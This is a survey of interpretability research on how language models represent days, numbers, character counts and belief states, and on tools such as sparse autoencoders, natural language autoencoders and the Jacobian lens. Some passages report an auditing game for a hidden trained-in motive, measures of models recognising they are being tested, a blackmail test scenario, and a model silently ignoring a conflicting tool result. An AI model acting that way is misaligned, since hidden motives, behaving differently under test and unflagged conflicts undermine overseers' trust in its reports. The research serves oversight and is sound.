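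One circle with 113 places would separate the candidate answers poorly, because the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five circles, on which adding 1 moves the point by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places out of 113. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71 on the first circle and less than zero on the other four. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbour about −2.

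Nanda and his co-authors inferred this account from repeating patterns in the weights, and tested it by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores raised the error considerably. Removing almost everything else lowered the error by 70%, which suggests that the removed parts were mostly noise. They also ran tests on the hidden activations, where five cosines and five sines correspond to ten directions. Keeping only those ten directions halved the error, and removing them made the network worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

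Few geometric descriptions are as complete as this one. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. But the network had only one task, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Testing whether a network uses a shape

A language model performs many tasks, so a circle in a plot of its activations may be unrelated to arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues trace such circles to correlations in the training text, where neighbouring days or months tend to occur in similar contexts. A two-dimensional plot can also distort how the activations are arranged, and a researcher who tries enough viewing angles may find one that makes them look circular.

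Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes by grouping sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions. They found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then gave several models sentences to complete, such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 got 8 of 49 right, when guessing would give about 7, so a circle of weekdays is not enough for weekday arithmetic. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the equivalent task with months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143.

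An intervention can show whether the better models use the circle. The researcher leaves the sentence about Monday unchanged, but moves the activation at the word "Monday" to Thursday's place on the circle, then runs the later layers. If those layers take the day from the circle, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. Engels et al. also replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could affect the answer.

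In the early layers of both models, moving the point had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Tests of positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral suggested that the angle encodes the day. Later computation depends on the circle, so it meets the condition for an internal representation.

Researchers need to compare the result of such a test with the effect of replacing the whole activation, which shows how large the effect could be, and with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, which shows how much disturbance alone can change the output. The result also applies only to the layer and text position where the researcher intervened. Engels et al. showed that the models read the starting day from a circular representation, but not that they add by rotating it.

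### A helix for ordinary numbers

Written numbers have repeating parts, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around. For example, the last digit repeats every ten numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding 37 and 25 then means adding their positions on each circle.

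| Circle repeats every | Position of 37 | Position of 25 | Position of the sum, 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 37 | 25 | 62 |

The paper tests this by running GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then replacing the activation at that number with the point on the helix for the original number. If the helix contains the information needed for the sum, the score of the original answer should rise. The paper compares this replacement with three others: the complete original activation, the activation's first nine principal components, and a smooth polynomial curve. The helix also uses nine numbers, so the comparison with the principal components is fair.

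| Task, with a as the number | Complete activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix restored most of the effect of the full activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the method does not work with just any set of curves. Removing the helix hurt addition roughly as much as removing the full activation. On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components, which suggests that those tasks also depend on something else in the activations.

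Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the circles, as the network trained on remainders does. They cite a competing account by Nikankin and co-authors, in which individual units implement a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. The table shows that the models use the helix to represent the numbers they add, but not how the later layers combine those numbers.

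### The calendar circle does not do the adding

These findings suggest two ways to work out the month six months after August. A network could rotate a circle of twelve months by six places, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer, so accuracy can't show which one a network uses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by moving activations between different kinds of question in Llama 3.1 8B.

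If the model used only a circle of twelve places, it could not distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, because both land on March. The researchers took activations from questions about months and inserted them into plain addition problems. In more than 60% of cases, the model output either the sum implied by the months question, such as 14 for "six months after August", or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. When two months questions had the same answer but different sums, the model output different numbers.

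Some wrong answers came from the conversion. On questions about months that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the same procedure produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions.

The calendar circle was present at the word for the month throughout the network. At the end of the question, where the model combines the month with the number, no reliable circle appeared until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found circles at layer 18 that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, whether the question was about months, weekdays, hours or plain sums. They identified 28 units, about 0.2% of the layer, that contribute to these circles. Switching off those units reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other units reduced it only to 86%.

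The model therefore plausibly still adds by rotation, but on circles for decimal numbers rather than on the calendar. This is consistent with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which concerned the starting day. The study covered one model and questions that count forwards, and it leaves open how the model converts 14 to February. Steering the model by moving points on the number circles also required enlarging the circles tenfold, so other parts of the activation probably matter too.

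### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Drawing a circle through the points for the seven days of the week implies that the positions between them mean something. Engels and his co-authors reported some evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" shifted it towards Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the activations for the seven days of the week in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. (A manifold is a curve, surface or similar shape in a larger space.) They moved activations from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the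 centre, where there are no days. Moving along the curve shifted the model's answers through the days in order. Moving along the straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and on some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any of the candidate answers.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the arcs between days mean anything. Layer 28 is near the end of the 32-layer model, so a gradual change there leads almost directly to a gradual change in the answer. When they moved the activation at layer 2 instead, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

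They then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the circle.

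Sentences that were uncertain between two days did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," the activations stayed near one of the two days but moved towards the centre. Activations from ordinary web text formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect that the preceding words had on all seven days alike.

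Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might fill its curve. They also note that part of the evidence rests on the idea that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes have little effect, and researchers do not yet understand why they do. Still, seven dots in a ring depict weekdays more faithfully than a continuous circle does, even when an intervention has confirmed that the network uses the order of the days.

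### Counting characters along a curve

The number of characters in a line of text can take many neighbouring values, so it is a better candidate for a continuous curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before the next word, "tin" would bring the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. The model's input consists only of tokens, which do not directly show how long a line is.

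The researchers averaged the model's early activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A weighted sum of the activations still accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count, much as the height of a step in a spiral staircase gives its number even though the staircase winds.

A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without very large numbers. On a straight line, a network would have to pack 150 counts closely together or use very large numbers for the high ones. The network can also rotate the curve, which is how it compares the current count with the width of the line of text.

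In a simplified version with two circles, the current count i and the line width k are placed at angles of i and k small steps. The cosine of the angle between them is highest when i equals k, which is too late to choose a shorter word. If the network first rotates the count forward by three steps, the cosine is highest when k − i = 3, so its peak signals that three characters remain.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, apply this kind of twist. Before the twist, the directions for counts and widths match only weakly, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards they match almost perfectly, with a small offset. One head cannot determine the distance on its own. For example, a cosine that peaks at 11 remaining characters has the same value at 5 and 17. Several heads with different offsets together provide a precise estimate.

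The final step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model encodes these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

Interventions support the account. Removing the six dimensions that represent the character count greatly increased the model's error where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. The researchers could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average activation for the current count with the average for another count. They found strings of characters that disrupted the counting, and called these strings "visual illusions". The curve is a non-anthropomorphic representation, but the phrase "visual illusions" is anthropomorphic,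 as is the researchers' statement that language models "perceive" the layout of text.

### Belief states as points in a triangle

The shapes described so far encode days, numbers and counts, but a shape can also encode probabilities. Suppose a process is always in one of three hidden states, and an observer sees only the letters it produces. The observer's belief state is the probability distribution over those states, given the letters so far. The term comes from probability theory and doesn't imply that anyone holds an opinion.

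Each belief state is a point in a triangle. A corner means certainty about one state, and the centre means all three states are equally likely. In an invented example, each state produces its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. After each letter, the process has an 80% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random.

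| Observation | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Letter "a" appears | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The process may change state | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Letter "b" appears | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

Every sequence of letters leads to a point in the triangle. For certain processes, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated this pattern for a process called Mess3, then trained a transformer on its output. They found a two-dimensional view of the residual stream in which the activations closely resembled the predicted fractal.

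The result is striking because the researchers derived an intricate shape before looking for it, and the network was trained only on the visible output. But a match in a projection shows only that the belief state can be recovered from the activations. To show that the network uses it, a researcher would have to move an activation to another point in the triangle and check whether the predictions change accordingly. The process was also artificial, with a known set of hidden states. There is no such list for ordinary text, so nobody can calculate in advance what shape to look for.

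### The researcher chooses the shape

In each of these studies, the researchers already knew the order of the days, the value of each number or the length of each line, and looked for a shape that fitted. Gurnee and colleagues report that their first attempt made little progress because they were testing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They saw which quantities to measure only after they examined the model's sparse features. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult when nobody knows how to put the relevant property on a scale.

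Analyzing an orderly computation with the wrong shape can make it look messy. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that multiply numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. Earlier analyses used the circles that suit addition and found a mixture of all frequencies. The computation looked simple once the researcher arranged the numbers in a different order.

For remainders after division by 7, one such order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Each number after the first is the remainder when three times the previous number is divided by 7. If we arrange the numbers in this order around a circle, with the places numbered from 0, then 2 is at place 2 and 6 is at place 3. Adding the places gives 5, and the number at place 5 is 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. Multiplication is therefore a rotation when the numbers are in this unfamiliar order.

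Networks trained on the same task can compute the answer in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a "pizza" algorithm as an alternative to the clock-like one in some small transformers trained on remainders. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for remainders after division by 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. A description of one network's computation may therefore be wrong for another network that is equally accurate on the task.

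The best-understood cases also have a convenient structure, since days, months and remainders repeat and character counts have a natural order. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the circular method elegant but specific to this kind of addition. Nothing comparable exists for how a model summarizes a novel or chooses to refuse politely. Even if a researcher found a clear shape there, they might not know what its positions stand for, because the form of a representation and its meaning to people are separate questions, as Pierucci and colleagues point out.

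A correct shape may also be hard to read. Most people can follow seven days on a clock face without mathematics, but the helix for two-digit numbers needs nine coordinates. The curve for character counts needs six, which Gurnee et al. printed as two three-dimensional views. The formula cos(2π(a + b − c)/7) is exact and not anthropomorphic, but a newspaper reader who has forgotten trigonometry would learn more from the clock face.

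## What happens when activations are translated into words or pictures?

Researchers can start from an activation, rather than from a shape they expect to find, and translate it into something people can take in without mathematics, such as a set of labelled features, a paragraph of English or a small picture. Some methods also turn the result back into an activation, so researchers can measure how much the translation lost.

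### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers developed it to deal with superposition. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe the standard design. An encoder takes an activation x and calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and a decoder uses the list of strengths, f, to rebuild the activation:

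f = max(0, W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers, but typically fewer than 1% of them have a strength above zero for any one input. In a common version, training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second adds a sparsity penalty for every feature in use, with its weight set by λ.

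The earlier example of three features stored in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly those three arrows, and an input activates feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.4. The activation is then (0.8, 0.35). The table compares two ways of describing it.

| Description | Reconstruction error | Sum of strengths | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.5 |
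|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Feature 1 at 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The correct description has the lower total under the lower penalty, but under the higher penalty the shorter description does. Feature 2 is then left in the unexplained remainder, x − x̂, which here makes up 16% of the activation's squared length. Later layers still receive feature 2, but someone who looked only at the dictionary entries would not know it was there.

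The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a good deal in large models. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 with one set of its activations replaced by the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

### Language models that label features

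The features in the dictionary come without labels. As with single units, a researcher can infer a feature's label from the passages that activate it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another that activates on "freind" and "recieve", which suggests typing errors. But a typical dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so researchers usually give the passages to a language model and ask it for a label. They then test the label by giving it to a language model with some new passages and asking it to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

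Language models therefore both write the labels and grade them. DECODE is a program that brings people back into this process. Its developers tried it on all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9b, an open language model. Each feature had labels from three language models. Three interpretability experts sorted a selection of the features into five categories, and a simple classifier extended each expert's judgements to the rest.

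| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels describe the feature well | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| The feature activates on passages with nothing in common | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| The labels miss a shared spelling or word part | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| The labels miss a shared topic or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the failures were in the features, so a better labelling model would not have fixed them. This would not have been clear from automatic scores alone. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features using only those scores, they correctly identified just 10% of the incoherent features in a reference set and classed 58% of them as well explained.

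The percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final diagnosis to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier's extensions often disagreed with the reference set, which one of the researchers had compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. But the three experts worked separately and still agreed on the main source of failure.

The rarest failure is also the hardest to notice, because a label can correctly describe the passages that activate a feature without revealing an exception. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Only someone who compared the two features would see that the first arbitrarily excludes "state", and that a researcher who switched it off to remove "sta" words would miss one of the most common.

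Labels can also influence the people who check them. One expert read the suggested label "missing" before the passages, found few that mentioned anything missing, and rejected the label. The expert accepted it later, after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the passages first did not have to reverse any judgements for this reason.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting numbers. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only about 30% of their features in common. A dictionary is therefore one of several possible ways to divide up a layer, and many of its features may depend as much on the starting numbers as on the network.

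Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights, and the automatic procedure scored the resulting features about as highly as those from trained models. Activations in an untrained network still depend on the input, so a feature can respond reliably to the word "state" and be accurately labeled that way. The label describes when the feature activates, but it doesn't show that the network learned the distinction or uses it.

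### Joining labelled features into a causal diagram

An attribution graph is meant to show how a model uses features on a single prompt. Arrows connect the features that are active on that prompt, and each arrow gives an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. The estimates usually come from gradients.

When both inputs to the two-unit network are on, h1 has the value 2 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 2 to the output, and h2 has the value 1 and a weight of −2, so it contributes −2. With h1 labelled "number of inputs on" and h2 labelled "both on", the graph shows these contributions as arrows of +2 and −2, which cancel. If only x1 is on, the arrow from "both on" disappears and the arrow from "number of inputs on" shrinks to +1.

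In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to investigate a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature labelled "ends in 91" was active while the model processed the question, before it called the tool. A feature labelled "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result but contributed less to the final answer.

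This account is more specific than "the model ignored the tool", since both numbers reached the last step and one outweighed the other. The labels are also easy to check, unlike those of most features. A graph about a legal opinion or a refusal would have to rely on vaguer labels, with all the problems DECODE found, and its arrows can only connect features in the dictionary.

### A paragraph instead of a dictionary

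A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation from the strengths of its features without using their labels, so a wrong label doesn't affect the reconstruction error. Natural Language Autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, rebuild the activation from the words themselves.

The method uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and produces an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. The reconstructor is trained directly on this error. The verbaliser is trained by reward: it writes several descriptions of each activation, and those that allow a better reconstruction score higher. A penalty discourages text that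 differs too much from the model's usual language.

The researchers report the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always predicting the mean activation scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1.

Readers of these descriptions can find things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one example, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the question mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data.

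Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports an auditing game in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that developers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when it had the descriptions and in less than 3% when it didn't. The outcome depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, but those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits the motive produced.

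The most widely quoted results concern whether a model's activations encode that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A response counted if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, so the figures can be compared with each other but don't give the probability that the model assigned to being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also met the criterion, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. The measure may therefore detect that a conversation is about tests, as well as that the model represents itself as being tested.

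Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by rewriting test questions to look more natural and by pushing the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Each time, the measure moved in the expected direction or stayed level. But in one test, which gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test.

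### Two readers of the same text

Pierucci and colleagues describe reconstruction quality as a measure of how much information survives translation into language. But it measures only what the reconstructor recovers from the text, and a human reader may get less information, or different information, from the same text.

The two-unit network has only three possible hidden activations: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Suppose a verbaliser wrote "apple" for the first, "river" for the second and "Tuesday" for the third. A reconstructor trained alongside it would soon learn the code and rebuild every activation exactly. The score would be a perfect 1, even though a reader would learn nothing about the inputs from these words.

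Something like this happened in early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, when descriptions in some runs turned into garbled text while the score rose. They prevented it by first training both copies on summaries of passages written by Claude Opus 4.5. That step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 and meant that the verbaliser began with readable English.

Researchers tested the finished systems for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly. This rules out a code that depends heavily on exact wording or order, but the test could miss a consistent swap of meanings. If "cat" always stood for dogs, replacing it with "feline" would probably work just as well, because the reconstructor began as a language model that processes the two words in similar ways.

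A wholesale swap is unlikely for a different reason. Readers can compare the descriptions with the original passage, and the general themes are usually right. The details are often wrong, though, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

Such a mistake can still help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, the reconstruction worsened most for true claims, less for false claims on the right subject, and least for irrelevant ones. The name of the wrong chronicle still points towards Korean history, so it helps to locate the activation, even though it misleads a person who reads it as a statement about the passage. These differences were noisy, so nobody can use the reconstruction error to pick out the false sentences in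 a particular description.

Editing the text and watching the model's output gives stronger evidence that the two readings overlap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, which the model normally completes with a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and rebuilt the activations from both versions. Adding the difference to the model's activation produced a line ending in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that promised a reward for even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers, although the edit named no numbers. This result is more persuasive, but the behaviour it relies on was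 fragile and did not reproduce through the public version of the model.

The descriptions also have a style that does not come from the activation. For the first summaries, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about". The layout of those summaries persisted through all later training, and their psychological tone may have too. A description from the blackmail test included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The activation may well encode signs that the scenario is artificial, but the expression of feeling manipulated could come from the verbaliser, which learned to write from human text. The verbaliser may also infer more than the activation contains, and researchers cannot trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activation.

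The score also counts all variance equally, even though later layers may rely heavily on a part of the activation that varies little. A description that explains 70% of the variance could in principle miss that part altogether.

### Reading the words that an activation favours

Researchers can use the Jacobian lens to look for such a part. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), introduced it as a way to find the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

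An older method, the logit lens, takes the activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one, where the model converts it into scores for every token. This works badly in early layers because the model does not use the same directions throughout. The Jacobian lens adds a correction. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

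J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual conversion gives a ranked list of words. J is averaged across prompts because a direction can have an effect in one context that it doesn't have in others. If a change raises the score of "eight" by 0.9 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.9 in another, the average is 0. If it raises the score by 0.8 in one prompt and 0.6 in the other, the average is 0.7, which suggests a general tendency towards the word.

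When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens lists "spider" in the model's middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the substituted concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

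A poor list of words may be due to the lens rather than the layer, as a study of image patches shows. A vision-language model turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers and feeds them to a language model alongside the text. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran 2.99 million picture captions through language models and stored the activation of every word. Their method describes a patch with the stored words whose activations are most similar to the patch's own, each shown in its caption, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

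Across 15 models, this method made 68% of patches interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a method that compares patches with the model's input vocabulary. GPT-5 judged all three methods by the same generous criterion, accepting a patch if any of five words fitted it, even if the word referred to something elsewhere in the picture. Because all three were judged in the same way and GPT-5's verdicts agreed fairly well with people's, the earlier lenses had probably made these layers look more obscure than they are. However, the method always finds a nearest caption, so it returns human words for every patch, including those it describes badly.

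### What happens outside J-space

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of the lens's word directions. About 25 of these directions are usually active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

The part of an activation pattern inside J-space is small but has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers prompted Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had split the activation pattern for each candidate into a part inside J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it, which held the rest. Swapping the inside parts of two candidates put the new one among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside parts.

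Some of this follows from the definition, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The results on two-step questions are less circular. So is an experiment on line breaks, a task for which an earlier study had found a winding curve that encodes the number of characters. When Sonnet 4.5 simply continued a passage of fixed width, it broke its lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. In J-space, changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties made no difference.

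When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared. The model's output was 46, and after the same change it was 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the output changed from F to S. The model therefore has the character count in all three cases but uses a version in J-space only when the task is to report the count or do something unusual with it.

The model also works outside J-space when it continues a Spanish passage in Spanish or detects a French sentence in the middle of it. Many of the sparse-autoencoder features outside J-space concern grammar and bookkeeping. The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements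 barely declined. Arithmetic was much less affected if the model could write out its steps.

The boundary of J-space depends partly on the vocabulary. Each direction belongs to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to name may seem to lie outside J-space only because the basic lens has no entry for it. Swapping small numbers often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model computes with them elsewhere or encodes them in directions that differ from those of the number words. A concept outside J-space may therefore still be expressible in words, and it would take separate evidence to show whether networks use distinctions with no human equivalent.

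### A term from theories of the human mind

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from neuroscience. In the original theory, many specialised brain processes run without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can use. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, as Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains.

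Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment as independent experts. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and say the paper they were commenting on was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the experiments, but it also means the commentary is not an outside check on a finished result.

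The comparison led the researchers to experiments they might not have thought of otherwise. The theory predicts that an ambiguous input will shift suddenly towards one interpretation when it enters the workspace. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names and found that activations reflected the mixture smoothly in early layers, then settled near one country or the other from about 38% of the way through the model.

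Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the theory have no clear counterpart. The brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth between regions, while a transformer computes each token in a single pass through its layers. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences. But the term has strong psychological connotations, and Anthropic's public summary says that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". A plainer description is that removing ten directions per position ruined the model's answers to questions with an unstated intermediate step.

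The same caution applies to an experiment in which the researchers asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions, the answers used far less language about feeling and sensation. Descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news lost the same kind of language, so the removal affects how vividly the models describe any experience, including other people's.

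### A language model that runs through pictures

Activations can be translated into pictures instead of words. Furuichi and Phan's Pixel Auto-Encoder takes the 2,048 numbers that layer 14 of the small language model LFM3-1.7B produces for each token and converts them into a square of 32 × 32 pixels, each in one of 32 colours. A decoder turns the pixels back into 2,048 numbers, which the remaining layers use in place of the originals. The picture is therefore part of the model's computation, and any information missing from it is unavailable to the later layers.

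At first, training only reduced the reconstruction error, and the pixels looked like noise. To make them recognisable, Furuichi and Phan took 1,613 simple drawings from a symbol library, each for a concept such as "ram" or "milk". They had the language model write paragraphs about each concept and averaged the model's activations just before the relevant word. They then matched each token in the training text to the drawing whose average was closest to the token's activation, and added a second penalty that pushed the pixels towards that drawing. The penalty was strong where the match was clear and zero for the half of the tokens with the poorest matches.

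They measured how much worse the predictions became using perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Version of the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original, without pictures | 19.5 |
| Pixels free to look like anything | 20.8 |
| Pixels pushed towards recognisable drawings | 26.2 |
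| The same, after further training of the later layers | 24.5 |

Passing the activations through a small picture added little reconstruction error. Most of the increase came from requiring the picture to look like something, and the error was highest where that requirement was strongest. It was almost three times as high for the tokens with the clearest matches as for tokens whose pictures didn't have to resemble a drawing.

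Even the recognisable pictures contain more than their subject. Furuichi and Phan selected the 10% of positions where the pixels most resembled the target drawing and gave a few pixels random colours.

| Pixels changed | Similarity to the drawing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 41.2 |
| 1%, or about ten pixels | 0.880 | 84.1 |
| 5%, or about fifty pixels | 0.813 | 727 |

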